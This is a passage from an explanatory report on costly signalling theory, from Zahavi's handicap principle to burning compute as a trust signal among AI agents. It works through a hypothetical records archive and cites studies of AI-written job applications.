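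This paper, which Grafen co-wrote, is the best defence of his approach. Biernaskie and colleagues accept the critics' main result, that an honest signal can cost little if faking it would cost enough. They then explain why some honest signals cost little and others a lot. The general formula doesn't settle this, because it allows any D(q). They suggest that barn swallows' tails were closely tied to quality at the start, and peacocks' tails only loosely. This is still a hypothesis, since nobody has measured β for an ancestral peacock. They also acknowledge that the females in their model read tails without error, whereas real females would make more mistakes with a trait only loosely tied to quality and might never have started choosing by it.

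### An experiment with students

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two explanations against each other with 196 students in a computer laboratory in Budapest. The students played in groups of 12, 16 or 20. In each round, half were senders and half were receivers, and the computer made half of the senders high-quality and half low-quality. Each sender chose one of two arbitrary symbols, and a receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to give the sender a resource. A sender who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. A receiver earned 1,200 forints for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the students changed roles and partners from round to round.

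The experimenters set the equilibrium cost, which is what a high-quality sender paid for the stronger symbol, at 100 forints, zero, or minus 100 (a bonus). They also varied how much more the stronger symbol cost than the weaker one. In some games there was no difference. In others the difference was 1,500 forints for both kinds of sender, which is more than the resource was worth. In the rest it was 1,500 for low-quality senders and only 200 for high-quality senders. Combining the two variables gave nine versions of the game, and each group played three.

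Only the last arrangement meets the condition for honesty. In it, a high-quality sender who uses the strong symbol and is believed gains 1,200 − 200 = 1,000 forints, while a low-quality sender who does the same loses 300. The results were consistent with that condition.

| Extra cost of the strong symbol | Symbol matched the sender's type | Receiver acted on the symbol | Receiver decided correctly |
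|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| 1,500 for both types | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |

Guessing would give about 50% in every column. The cost of the strong symbol to high-quality senders made little difference to honesty. Symbols matched types in 59.4% of cases when the strong symbol carried a bonus, 57.0% when it was free and 60.3% when it cost 100 forints, and these differences were not statistically significant. Honesty was highest in the version that combined a bonus with the right difference in costs, which Zahavi's principle would not predict.

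Differential cost had a large, clear effect. The finding that equilibrium cost had no effect is weaker, because that cost ranged only from −100 to +100 forints, against a prize of 1,200. Also, in the games where a sender paid the same whichever symbol it chose, the payment couldn't show anything, so Zahavi could fairly have said it wasn't a handicap.

The students never separated completely. By the last rounds of the games with the right cost difference, more than 90% of low-quality senders used the weak symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the strong one. Receivers still gave the resource in response to about a third of weak symbols. Számadó and colleagues suggest that 20 rounds may have been too few to learn the game. They add that people who keep changing roles have a reason to keep the signals useful, and that some people prefer to tell the truth. Agents that only sell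 would lack the incentive that comes from changing roles.

### What field studies can show

Biologists have measured the costs of animal signals for decades, and several studies have found lower costs than the handicap principle would suggest. Begging calls take little energy, the peacock's train doesn't seem to hinder his movement, and one study of a non-territorial lizard found that its sexually selected traits did not reduce survival. These findings are evidence against the claim that every honest signal is wasteful. But they can't show what keeps the signals honest, because that depends on the cost to animals that cheat, and such animals are rare or absent where signalling is honest.

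Many signals are both honest and costly, but, as Számadó and colleagues point out in their general theory of signalling, this doesn't show that the cost makes them honest. They also object to using energy, hormones or immune function as proxies for fitness. A male who spends more energy on display may leave more offspring in the end, so they prefer to call such spending an investment.

That objection also weakens some of the evidence against handicaps, namely that begging calls take little energy to produce. If energy use is a poor guide to fitness, begging may still be costly in other ways. Fraser notes that the main cost may be that predators hear the calls and find the nest.

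A proper test would make animals cheat by lengthening the tails of weak and strong males by the same amount, then compare what each group lost in survival with what it gained in matings. The Swedish biologist Malte Andersson did something like the first half of this in 1982, when he altered the tails of male widowbirds. Számadó and colleagues interpret that experiment and others like it as showing that large ornaments are good investments, not wasteful handicaps. But an average increase in matings for long-tailed males doesn't show whether long tails would harm weak males more than strong ones, and honesty depends on that difference. The theoretical case against the handicap principle is therefore firmer than the case from field data.

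### Partly honest signals

An honest signal does have to be expensive when it costs every sender the same, because cheating then can't cost more than honest signalling does in equilibrium. A common fee must be at least $8 to keep dishonest sellers out of the archive's market, and trustworthy sellers have to pay it too. A lower fee can still carry some information if the buyer doesn't accept everyone who pays it.

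Suppose only a quarter of sellers are honest and the fee is $2. With the same gains and losses as before, the buyer should hire payers only if at least 40% of them are honest. If it hired every payer, every seller would pay, so only 25% of payers would be honest and the buyer would do better to hire nobody. If it hired nobody, no seller would pay. If only honest sellers paid, the buyer should hire every payer, and then the dishonest sellers would start paying too.

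This market has a hybrid equilibrium, in which the buyer hires one payer in four and half of the dishonest sellers pay. A dishonest seller expects 0.25 × $8 − $2 = $0 from paying, so it is indifferent to paying. A trustworthy seller expects 0.25 × $20 − $2 = $3, so it always pays. Out of 200 sellers, 50 trustworthy and 75 dishonest ones pay, so 40% of payers are trustworthy. At that share the buyer is indifferent to hiring a payer, and it knows that any seller that hasn't paid is dishonest.

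Such a signal is informative, but only the trustworthy sellers benefit from it. The buyer breaks even on the payers it hires, so on average it does no better than if it hired nobody. The trustworthy sellers gain more as the fee rises. At a $4 fee, the buyer hires half of the payers and each trustworthy seller expects $6. As the fee approaches zero, the buyer hires almost no one and the signal approaches cheap talk.

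*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) compares how readily the two kinds of honesty evolve. It uses the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised in 1991 as a simple illustration of the handicap principle. A child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. The child can send a signal, at the same cost in either state, and its parent decides whether to give it a resource. The game works by differential benefit, because a needy child gains more from the resource than a healthy one. The parent has some stake in the child's fitness because they are related, but would rather keep the resource if the child is healthy.

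The researchers randomly drew 1,000 versions of the game in which a fully honest, costly signal is stable. For each version, they started 1,000 simulated populations from random mixtures of strategies and let strategies that did better than average spread. In almost half of the versions, hardly any population ended in costly honest signalling. In most of the others, the costly signal did best when its cost was close to the lowest that could keep it honest. In the same kind of test on games where the signal's cost was too low for full honesty, partly honest signalling evolved much more readily.

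They then gave the child a choice between a costly signal and a cheap one, so either system could develop in the same population. In the vast majority of 1,000 random versions, the hybrid equilibrium was more likely than costly full honesty. Costly full honesty was more likely only if the costly signal's cost was near the minimum and the cheap signal's cost was near zero.

Kane and Zollman's simulations show that a signal can be stable in theory and still be unlikely to arise. A market that introduced a fee high enough to separate sellers perfectly might never get buyers and sellers to start relying on it. The simulations don't show that partly honest signals are common in nature, because Kane and Zollman drew the benefits and costs evenly from all permitted values, and real animals may not be spread that way. The simulations also have no mutation or random drift, and populations can settle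 where nobody signals. Kane and Zollman compared the handicap principle with only one rival, and left out signals that cost cheats more than honest senders.

### Is a punished lie a costly signal?

John Maynard Smith and David Harper, in a 2003 book on animal signals, did not call punishment aimed only at liars a handicap, because in a settled population few animals lie and honest ones lose nothing. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki took a similar view in 2005 and added that they knew of no documented case of animals retaliating directly against consistent liars. Both pairs also held that punishment itself needs explaining, since it takes time and effort and can be dangerous.

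Fraser thinks that signals kept honest by punishment belong under costly signalling. He points out that both pairs already count some costs that other animals inflict. Fulmars, for example, are seabirds that compete for food by displaying breast to breast, which exposes them to injury if the rival attacks. Maynard Smith and Harper accept this risk as a signalling cost. Attacking is costly for the rival too, but nobody excludes the case for that reason, because the rival may win the food. Punishers may likewise gain more than they lose. Sometimes punishment costs them nothing extra, as when animals that choose their partners avoid known liars.

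He mainly argues that costly signalling theory was always about differential cost. He says even Zahavi's original handicap works because the same burden takes a smaller share of a strong animal's resources. The lethal-exaggeration model of Lachmann and colleagues is therefore a good example of costly signalling, although its inventors presented it as an objection. In that model, a sender that lies dies and an honest one loses nothing, so the difference in cost is as large as it could be.

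Számadó and colleagues would rather drop the term "costly signalling" and speak of trade-offs. Economists use the term for any model whose payoffs include a cost, whereas biologists usually take it to mean the handicap principle, and Számadó and colleagues blame this double meaning for the impression that mathematical models support Zahavi. Fraser and his opponents agree about what happens in the models, so this part of their dispute is about terminology, but the terminology has practical effects. Someone who takes "costly" to describe the honest sender will look for ways to make honest agents spend. A staked deposit, which an honest agent gets back, is a costly signal by Fraser's definition but not by Maynard Smith and Harper's.

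Fraser proposes sorting costs by source. Intrinsic costs, such as energy, materials and time, fall on the sender whatever anyone else does. Imposed costs, such as attack, predation and punishment, depend on how others act. Lachmann and colleagues had predicted that the signal itself can be cheap if a receiver can check a claim quickly and punish a lie, but that the cost has to be in the signal if the truth comes out only long afterwards, as with the genetic quality of a mate.

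Fraser offers two possible exceptions. Gazelles that spot a predator sometimes leap into the air, apparently at a real cost in energy, although a predator could test their speed by chasing them. And parents can't easily check how hungry a chick is, yet the main cost of its begging seems to come from predators. He concedes the evidence on both is disputed. The prediction is still a useful first guide for the archive's market, where the buyer can check a transcription the same day. An agent hired to manage someone's savings could cheat for years before the client found out, and it might then be too late to punish anyone.

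## What does burning compute show about an agent?

If a buyer can't check the work in time or punish anyone afterwards, the signal itself has to be costly, and burning compute is a simple way to make it so. Suppose the archive's agent asks each new seller to solve a puzzle that takes $10 of computing. A correct solution proves that somebody did the computing. Gupta and colleagues also require that a checker can tell which identity did it, so a seller can't present someone else's solution as its own.

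The archive then knows that the seller spent $10. It might infer that the seller has money to spare or expects to earn the $10 back by doing the work. A rich cheat has money to spare too, so the burn helps the archive only if it is evidence that the seller plans to do the work.

### Proof of wealth

In *KRNC*, Ehrlich and Guzova (2020) treat proof-of-work as evidence of wealth. Following Zahavi, they compare Bitcoin's puzzles to the peacock's tail. They argue that anyone who can waste computing power on arbitrary puzzles must be rich enough to buy it. The paper, which first appeared in 2019, proposes a new protocol for digital money, and both of them worked for the company behind it.

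Bitcoin is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and anyone can join under any number of names. If each name had one vote on what the ledger contains, a single operator could invent enough names to outvote everybody else. Bitcoin therefore requires evidence of spent compute and counts votes in proportion to computing power, which makes each vote cost money.

Burning compute doesn't show which participants are honest. Suppose honest people own 70% of the wealth that could go into computing power. If everybody burns compute in proportion to their wealth, attackers get 30% of the votes and can't take over. The ledger is safe because honest people hold most of the wealth, an assumption Ehrlich and Guzova call an honest majority of capital. They prove that without it, no scheme that gives out votes according to a resource people can buy is secure, because a rich enough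 attacker can buy enough of that resource.

The archive can't rely on that assumption, because it deals with one seller at a time. Even if honest people own 70% of all wealth, the people who own the other 30% can easily afford to burn $10.

Ehrlich and Guzova also argue that attackers may be willing to spend more than honest participants. An honest participant earns an ordinary reward for helping to maintain the ledger, whereas a successful attacker can spend the same money twice. If the attack is worth more than the reward, then g exceeds V, and a cost that is the same for everyone cannot keep out attackers without also keeping out honest participants.

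Their own remedy is to allocate votes by the money people already have. They treat this wealth as a cue, like the size that male tigers need anyway for fighting and hunting. The model has the same form as Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen's, with wealth replacing a male's quality and holdings of the counted resource replacing tail length.

The proof that participation would then cost nothing is weak. It assumes that a stable equilibrium exists if consensus requires one, then rules out any positive cost because that would make consensus impossible. The underlying point, that burning is a poor way to demonstrate wealth, still holds because someone can prove they have money by showing it and keeping it.

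Burning compute is no better at showing good faith directly, because the cost of a puzzle depends on hardware, electricity and software, not on what a seller plans to do once the buyer has paid in advance. Operators pay different prices for computing, but being honest doesn't lower the price. If the burn costs b, then c_T and c_D are both b. In the college game, by contrast, attending takes more effort from the daft students whom the employer wants to keep out.

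Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, discusses how AI developers, rather than agents, could signal good intentions. One of her questions about any signal is how hard it is to send without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A puzzle solution is very hard to produce without using compute, but a dishonest seller can produce one as easily as an honest seller, so it is not evidence of good faith. Similarly, the economist Thorstein Veblen, whom Gupta and colleagues quote, thought that a walking stick advertised that its owner's hands had no useful work to do, but carrying one does not show that the owner is honest.

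### When the archive will need more work

Burning compute is equally expensive for honest and dishonest sellers, so it can distinguish them only if honest sellers gain more from being accepted. This can happen when buyers and sellers deal with each other repeatedly.

Suppose the archive has a steady supply of records and a trustworthy seller earns $1 on each batch. After each batch, there is a 95% chance of another. The seller's expected earnings are

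V = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = $20.

A dishonest seller takes the $8 advance on the first batch, and the archive never deals with it again, so g is $8. If the archive accepts only sellers that have burned b, the burn works like a common fee, and any b from $8 to $20 separates the two kinds of seller.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the cheat's budget. An operator with a billion dollars that burns $10 to steal $8 loses $2, just as a poor one does, and being able to afford the loss is no reason to take it. But the seller needs to make a separate burn for each buyer, because a cheat that could show the same $10 burn to two buyers would collect $16.

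Some sellers would steal $8 rather than do honest work worth $20 because they can't do the work or plan to leave the market. A capable seller that intends to stay may also prefer to cheat if it can find a new buyer under a new name. Without a burn, it could take $8 from a different buyer every round instead of earning $1.

The burn needed to deter such an opportunist is slightly less than $8. Suppose the 5% chance of stopping is the chance that the seller leaves the market for good. Cheating earns it $7 more this round than working would. With probability 0.95, it is still in the market next round and has to burn b again for a new buyer to accept it. Cheating doesn't pay if 0.95b is at least 7, so b must be at least about $7.37. The $8 minimum applies to sellers that could never have earned the $1 honestly.

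The table shows how the range of useful burns changes with the chance of another batch, for advances of $8 and $50.

| Chance of another batch | Value of honest dealing (V) | Burns that work if g = $8 | Burns that work if g = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5 | none | none |
| 87.5% | $8 | $8 only | none |
| 95% | $20 | $8 to $20 | none |
| 98% | $50 | $8 to $50 | $50 only |
| 99% | $100 | $8 to $100 | $50 to $100 |

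If the archive pays $50 in advance and the chance of another batch is 95%, the gain from cheating (g) exceeds the value of honest dealing (V), and no burn that is equal for all sellers works. The same happens with the $8 advance if the chance of another batch is 80%, because honest dealing is then worth only $5 and cheating is worth more. In general, with $1 of profit per batch, an equal burn can work only if the chance of another batch is at least 1 − 1/g.

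So a burn is evidence that a seller expects a long relationship, which isn't quite the same as honesty. An honest seller that wants a single job, or has spare computing capacity for only a week, won't burn $8 to earn $1, and the archive would reject it along with the dishonest sellers.

### Gifts and entry dues

The idea of giving something up to begin a relationship is older than proof-of-work. Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, use an evolutionary model to show that a custom of giving gifts at the start of a relationship can lead to trust and cooperation. Their model predicts that the gifts may have little use value, even to someone who has few of them. They conclude that the custom of giving these useless gifts is itself useful.

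It makes sense for such gifts to be useless. If two new partners each hand over a $10 note, neither has paid anything, and a cheat could do the same with a new partner every day. If they exchange flowers that cost $10 and are worth almost nothing to the recipient, both have paid. Each new partner requires new flowers, so someone who keeps changing partners spends more than someone who stays with one. Burnt compute is like these flowers because the sender gives something up and the receiver gets nothing it could use or sell.

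*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies the same problem among strangers on the internet, who can discard a bad reputation by changing their names. It cites a newspaper report of a woman who invented an eating disorder to gain sympathy in an online support group. After the group found her out, she moved to other groups and told new stories.

In their model, a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, round after round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the past behaviour attached to each name. In every round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and new ones replace them.

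Punishing whoever defected in the previous round is enough to sustain cooperation if players can't change their names. With a new name, a defector can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. In theory, the players could prevent this by agreeing that everyone will defect forever after the first defection. But then one malicious player or one mistaken keypress would end all cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick show that cooperation survives mistakes if newcomers pay dues. To pay them, a newcomer cooperates with an established player who is allowed to defect some of the time. The newcomer then counts as established too. A player who cheats and changes names has to pay the dues again.

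Their formulas give the exact size of these dues. If 5% of players leave each round, which matches the archive's 95% chance of another batch, established players need to defect in about 54% of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer then loses about 1.03 in its first round. It later recovers about half of this by taking dues from others, so it ends up with about 19.5 over its lifetime instead of 20. The dues are small because a player who defects gains only 1 more than it would by cooperating.

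They also prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better than dues, provided that fewer than 30% of players leave each round and the population is large enough for some mistakes to occur in every round. Established players must do better than newcomers on average, since otherwise players would gain by cheating and starting again. The most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer some payoff from newcomers to established players. Starting newcomers on low-stakes deals and raising the stakes gradually is less efficient, because it holds newcomers back without benefiting anyone else.

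Burning compute has the same flaw. In this game, for burning to deter cheating as well as the dues do, each newcomer would have to burn compute worth about 1.05, and all of it would be lost. With dues, the population as a whole loses about 0.51 per newcomer, because established players gain part of what newcomers lose.

People have found ways to put newcomers at a disadvantage without relying on theory. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods but shipped to established buyers immediately. Among traders of Magic cards, those without a reputation had to send their cards first. The archive's request for part of the batch before it pays the advance works the same way.

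They also qualify the claim that wealth doesn't matter. In one version of their model, the prize is the enjoyment of the game and players pay an entry fee in money. A poor player values each dollar of the fee at 1, and a rich player values it at 0.01. If 10% of players leave each round, the fee must be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating and re-entering, because 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 is about 1, the gain from one defection. Poor players would not pay that much, because a lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 to them.

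The archive's argument avoids this because the cheat both gains and burns dollars. If an operator wants something else, such as a copy of the archive's records or damage to a competitor, then g is what the operator would pay for it. Rich operators will usually pay more, so in these cases g depends on the cheat's budget.

### Burning to show a plan

A burn can also indicate what a sender plans to do, even when others already know what kind of agent it is. Gupta and colleagues explain this with a lunch game. Two friends want to eat together, but the first prefers restaurant A and the second prefers B. If both go to A, the first gets 10 and the second gets 1. If both go to B, the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, each gets −1. Each knows the other's preferences but not where the other will go.

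Before they choose, the first friend visibly burns money worth 1. If he then ate at B, he would net 1 − 1 = 0, no more than if he had stayed at home. If he eats at A and his friend joins him, he nets 9. The second friend can work out that the burn makes sense only if he is going to A, and she does better to join him and get 1 than to eat alone and get −1.

This reasoning is fragile. With a burn of exactly 1, the first friend would be indifferent between eating at B and staying at home, so a slightly larger burn would be more convincing. The reasoning also requires the second friend to consider why he burned the money. If she is known to ignore the burn and go to B, he does best to burn nothing and meet her there, so that outcome is stable too. And if she can also burn money, their burns could signal different restaurants.

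A burn can work in the same way for a seller that is free to choose between working and cheating. If the seller burns $10, the archive can infer that the seller doesn't plan to take the $8 advance and disappear, because that plan would lose $2. For this inference, the archive only has to believe that the seller understands its own interests, not that some sellers are honest by nature.

The seller's plan, unlike the lunch plan, can change. Once the second friend is on her way to A, the first friend wants to go there too. But a seller that has burned $10 can't get the money back whatever it does next, so the burn no longer affects its choice. Suppose that after a year of good work, the archive offers a larger job with $50 in advance. The seller's future earnings from honest work are still only $20, so it does better to take the $50 and leave, even after paying $10 to start again elsewhere.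 The archive can trust the burn only while its advances are small enough that the seller earns more from honest work.

### What honest agents pay

The minimum burn is g, so every trustworthy seller has to destroy at least $8 of computing at the start of each new relationship, or 40% of the $20 the relationship is worth to it. Cheats destroy nothing because they stay away. If the archive hires ten new sellers, they waste at least $80 of computing.

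Whether the burn is worthwhile depends on how common cheats are. Suppose that an honest relationship is also worth $12 to the archive, that each cheat costs it $8, and that 100 sellers apply. If 90 are honest, they burn $720 in total, and the archive saves $80 by avoiding the ten cheats. If 50 are honest, they burn $400 and the archive saves $400, so the burn leaves the archive and the honest sellers no better off as a group. If only 25 are honest, the archive would hire nobody without the burn. With it, the archive hires those 25, and the archive and the seller each gain $12 from every relationship, for a total of $600.

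A fee paid in money would keep out the same cheats without destroying anything. Friedman and Resnick make this point by comparing slow registration procedures, which waste people's time, with registration fees, which only move money from one person to another. Agents that can pay each other over x402 could use a fee too.

If the archive kept the fee, though, it could make money by charging new sellers and never hiring them. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing the fee among everyone already in the market, but then some participants would stay only to collect their share, and those who expected to leave soon wouldn't recover what they had paid. Giving it to charity avoids both problems but still shuts out honest participants who gain little from the market. They prefer to make the fee unnecessary by having an intermediary issue each person a single pseudonym that the person can't replace.

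Burnt compute's main advantage over a fee is that it needs no recipient. Gupta and colleagues point out that burning a resource can also produce something useful, which may avoid some of the waste. The reCAPTCHA system asked people to prove that they were human by reading scanned words that computers couldn't recognise. Their answers transcribed hundreds of millions of words from old books, more accurately than professional transcribers. Researchers have also designed computing puzzles whose solutions are useful in science.

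Useful work is a signal only to the extent that the sender bears its cost. If a seller spends $12 on a puzzle and can sell the solution for $5, its net cost is only $7. That is less than the $8 advance, so cheating would still be profitable. The solution therefore has to benefit someone other than the sender, and the archive must be able to verify that the sender isn't being paid for it.

This case for AI agents is an inference from models of people. Gupta and colleagues' 2020 review of resource burning covers blockchains, distributed storage, and defences against floods of web traffic and fake reviews, but not markets in which agents hire each other. The trust scheme built on ERC-8004 covers such markets but doesn't require agents to burn compute. Neither work reports a test in which an AI agent burned compute to be trusted, so it is uncertain whether a buyer's agent would infer an honest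 plan from a $10 burn, as the second friend does in the lunch game, or ignore it.

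## What happens to a signal when its cost falls, or falls more for some senders?

The archive can choose how much computing a new seller must burn, but the dollar cost of that computing is falling. A burn keeps out dishonest sellers only if it costs them at least $8, so a puzzle that costs $10 today may be too cheap next year.

How soon that happens depends on the kind of computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured the price of inference (running a trained model) using data from April 2023 to March 2025. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across different tests and levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest falls were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

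Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, covers a longer period, 2020 to 2026, and finds that the price of a token, the short piece of text that models read and write, fell about 600-fold. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. These falls are much slower than those Epoch AI found, probably because Du follows classes of models that keep improving, while Epoch AI holds performance constant. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also hold performance constant and find that prices fell very fast, but that much of the recent progress on hard tests has needed more expensive models.

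Hardware gets cheaper more slowly than language model inference. *The Price of Progress* cites an Epoch AI estimate that hardware performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year. A proof-of-work puzzle is plain arithmetic, so its cost follows the price of hardware, and a $10 puzzle would cost about $7.70 a year later. If the archive asked instead for a task that needs a capable language model, the cost would follow the price of inference. If that price fell 40-fold in a year, a $10 task would then cost 25 cents.

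### When the price falls equally for everyone

Suppose a unit of computing costs every seller $0.01, and any burn between 800 units ($8) and 2,000 units ($20) separates honest sellers from dishonest ones. If the price falls 40-fold, to $0.00025, the archive can ask for 32,000 to 80,000 units instead. The burn still costs $8 to $20, and the archive can still check a solution for almost nothing. Cheaper computing therefore does the signal no lasting harm, but it doesn't save honest sellers any money.

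The archive does have to adjust the burn as prices fall. If it sets the burn at $20, the most an honest seller will pay, the price can fall by a factor of 2.5 before dishonest sellers find the burn worthwhile. The table shows how long that fall takes at each of the rates above.

| Kind of computing | Rate of change | Time for a $20 burn to fall to $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 30% more performance per dollar each year | 3.5 years |
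| Cheapest class of language model (Du) | price halves every 1.10 years | 1.5 years |
| GPT-4's level on science questions (Epoch AI) | price falls 40-fold a year | 3 months |

A burn set at $10 would last a much shorter time. The archive could avoid the problem by fixing the burn in dollars and calculating the number of units from the current price.

In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) show the effect of an equal fall in cost when the receiver can't ask for more. In their example, a professor writes a letter for a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical. A weak letter costs the professor nothing, and a strong one costs 4 in effort. The professor gains 10 if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

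In the notation used for the archive, V is 10 and g is 6. A strong letter costs only 4, too little to separate the students, so the outcome is a hybrid equilibrium like the one in the market with a $2 fee. The professor writes strong letters for every strong student and half of the typical ones. Two thirds of strong letters are therefore accurate, which makes the employer indifferent between hiring and not hiring. The employer hires after two thirds of strong letters, which makes the professor indifferent between exaggerating and not, because 6 × 2/3 − 4 = 0.

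Suppose an AI assistant reduces the cost of a strong letter to 1 for every student. For the professor to remain indifferent, the employer must hire on only one strong letter in six, because 6 × 1/6 − 1 = 0. A strong student's chance of being hired falls from 2/3 to 1/6, and the professor's average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. The employer breaks even in both cases. The professor would gain from a promise not to use the assistant, but the employer couldn't check whether the professor had kept the promise.

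A letter that cost 6 would solve the problem. The professor would write it only for strong students, the employer would hire all of them, and the professor's average payoff would be (10 − 6)/2 = 2. But the employer in the model has no way to request such a letter. It also isn't obvious what one would look like, since a professor has only so much to say about a student, whereas the archive can always lengthen a puzzle.

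### When some senders pay less

Write k_T for what a trustworthy seller pays for a unit of computing and k_D for what a dishonest seller pays. If the archive asks for n units, the signal costs them n × k_T and n × k_D. The honesty condition is then

n × k_T ≤ V and n × k_D ≥ g.

So n can't be more than V / k_T or less than g / k_D. Some n meets both limits only if g / k_D is no more than V / k_T, which rearranges to

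k_T / k_D ≤ V / g.

In the archive's case, V / g is 20 / 8 = 2.5, so a puzzle can separate the sellers only if honest ones pay at most 2.5 times as much per unit as dishonest ones. This condition doesn't depend on the number of units, so the archive can't meet it by asking for more. If both prices fall by the same factor, their ratio doesn't change.

Suppose an honest seller rents computing at $0.01 a unit, while a rich cheat pays $0.0001. To make the cheat spend $8, the archive would have to ask for 80,000 units, which would cost the honest seller $800 for a relationship worth $20. The honest seller will use at most 2,000 units, which would cost the cheat 20 cents.

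In general, the least that an honest seller must burn is $8 multiplied by the ratio of the two prices.

| Honest seller's price ÷ cheat's price | Least the honest seller must burn | Does the puzzle work if V = $20? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4 | yes |
| 1 | $8 | yes |
| 2 | $16 | yes |
| 2.5 | $20 | only just |
| 10 | $80 | no |
| 100 | $800 | no |

In the top row, differential cost separates honest sellers from cheats, and the burn is cheap for honest sellers because they pay a lower price. If the ratio were close to zero, they would pay almost nothing, as in the models of Zahavi's critics. Further down the table, honest sellers depend increasingly on having more to gain than cheats do. At a ratio of 100, a relationship would have to be worth $800 to an honest seller, so with a profit of $1 per batch, the chance of another batch would have to be 99.875%.

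The problem is the low price a cheat pays, not its large budget, though a large budget often brings a low price because a big operator can buy in bulk or own its machines. If some of those machines are idle, a puzzle costs it little more than the electricity. An honest seller can also pay more than a cheat without being poor. If prices fall 40-fold a year, an honest seller that switches to the cheapest model three months later than a cheat pays about 2.5 times as much for the same task, which already puts it at the limit.

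The archive could ignore rich cheats and ask for 800 units. Ordinary cheats would still stay away, and the puzzle would be useful as long as at least 40% of the sellers that solved it were honest. But a rich cheat would spend 8 cents to steal $8, so it would profit from returning repeatedly under new names. If the archive asked for 80,000 units to stop it, the only honest sellers left would be those that paid no more than $0.00025 a unit. The puzzle would then select sellers for their cheap computing, a trait the archive doesn't care about.

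### What happened to job applications

Language models have already made one costly signal easy to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with an asking price and a written proposal. The signal is how closely a proposal fits the job. Before language models, a worker could tailor a proposal only by reading the job post and writing a reply to it.

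Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew about 2.7 million applications. They had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the goal. The combined scores ranged from 0 to 18. They measured effort by the time between a worker opening the post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

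In that earlier period, a proposal one standard deviation better than average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on an application scored higher, and the pattern held across applications by the same worker. Among hired workers, those who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could therefore use a well-fitted proposal as a sign of care that they couldn't observe directly.

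From late March 2024 to the end of the data, the same improvement in a proposal was worth only $14.85. Scores no longer predicted five-star work, although the time a worker spent on a proposal still did. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer to write scored slightly lower. These proposals averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. The average job drew 63 applications, up from 29.

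Employers lost interest because they could no longer infer much about a worker from a well-fitted proposal, which a careless worker could now produce too. They could still tell a well-fitted proposal from a generic one, and the scores had become more spread out.

Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the earlier market in which writing takes less effort for abler workers, as education does in Spence's model. They used it to simulate a market with no written proposals. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%, and workers as a group are 4% worse off. Employers gain slightly because they hire cheaper workers. As in the professor's case, most of the loss falls on those who had something good to signal.

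These last figures describe an extreme case, because employers in the simulation have no proposals to read, whereas employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. The simulation also holds everything else at its earlier state, so it leaves out AI's effects on the jobs themselves. This isolates the effect of losing the signal, but the figures don't measure what happened on the website.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, look more closely at the website's AI tool, which appeared without warning on 19 April 2023. One click produced a letter that fitted the job, and employers couldn't see who had used the tool. Only workers on certain paid plans had access, so Cui and colleagues compared the change in those workers' results with the change in other workers' results. Their data cover eight months and 5 million letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing.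 They measured fit by the overlap in words between the letter and the job post.

The tool improved the best writers' letters 27% less than the weakest writers'. The link between how well a letter fit the job and the chance that an employer contacted the worker fell by 51%, and its link with a job offer fell by 79%. Employers relied a little more on workers' past reviews, whose link with being contacted rose by 5%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall hiring rate, though they call that result preliminary.

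Workers wrote only 17% of letters with the tool after its launch, so a signal can lose much of its value to receivers before most senders use the easier method. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, and some other workers were probably using it or ChatGPT. That complicates the estimates, and Cui and colleagues allow that GPT-4 may have affected the two groups of workers differently. Their study also doesn't independently confirm Galdin and Silbert's, because it uses the same website over part of the same period.

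Cui and colleagues compared letters by the same worker and found that, among workers who used the tool, spending longer editing the draft was associated with a higher chance of an offer. Effort may therefore still show in ways that neither a word count nor a nine-question score can measure.

### When the saving goes to the better sender

Cheaper writing doesn't have to make a signal worse. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that the outcome depends on whether AI helps experts or novices more. In their model, the quality of a pitch is

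s = a + e_n + e_g + noise,

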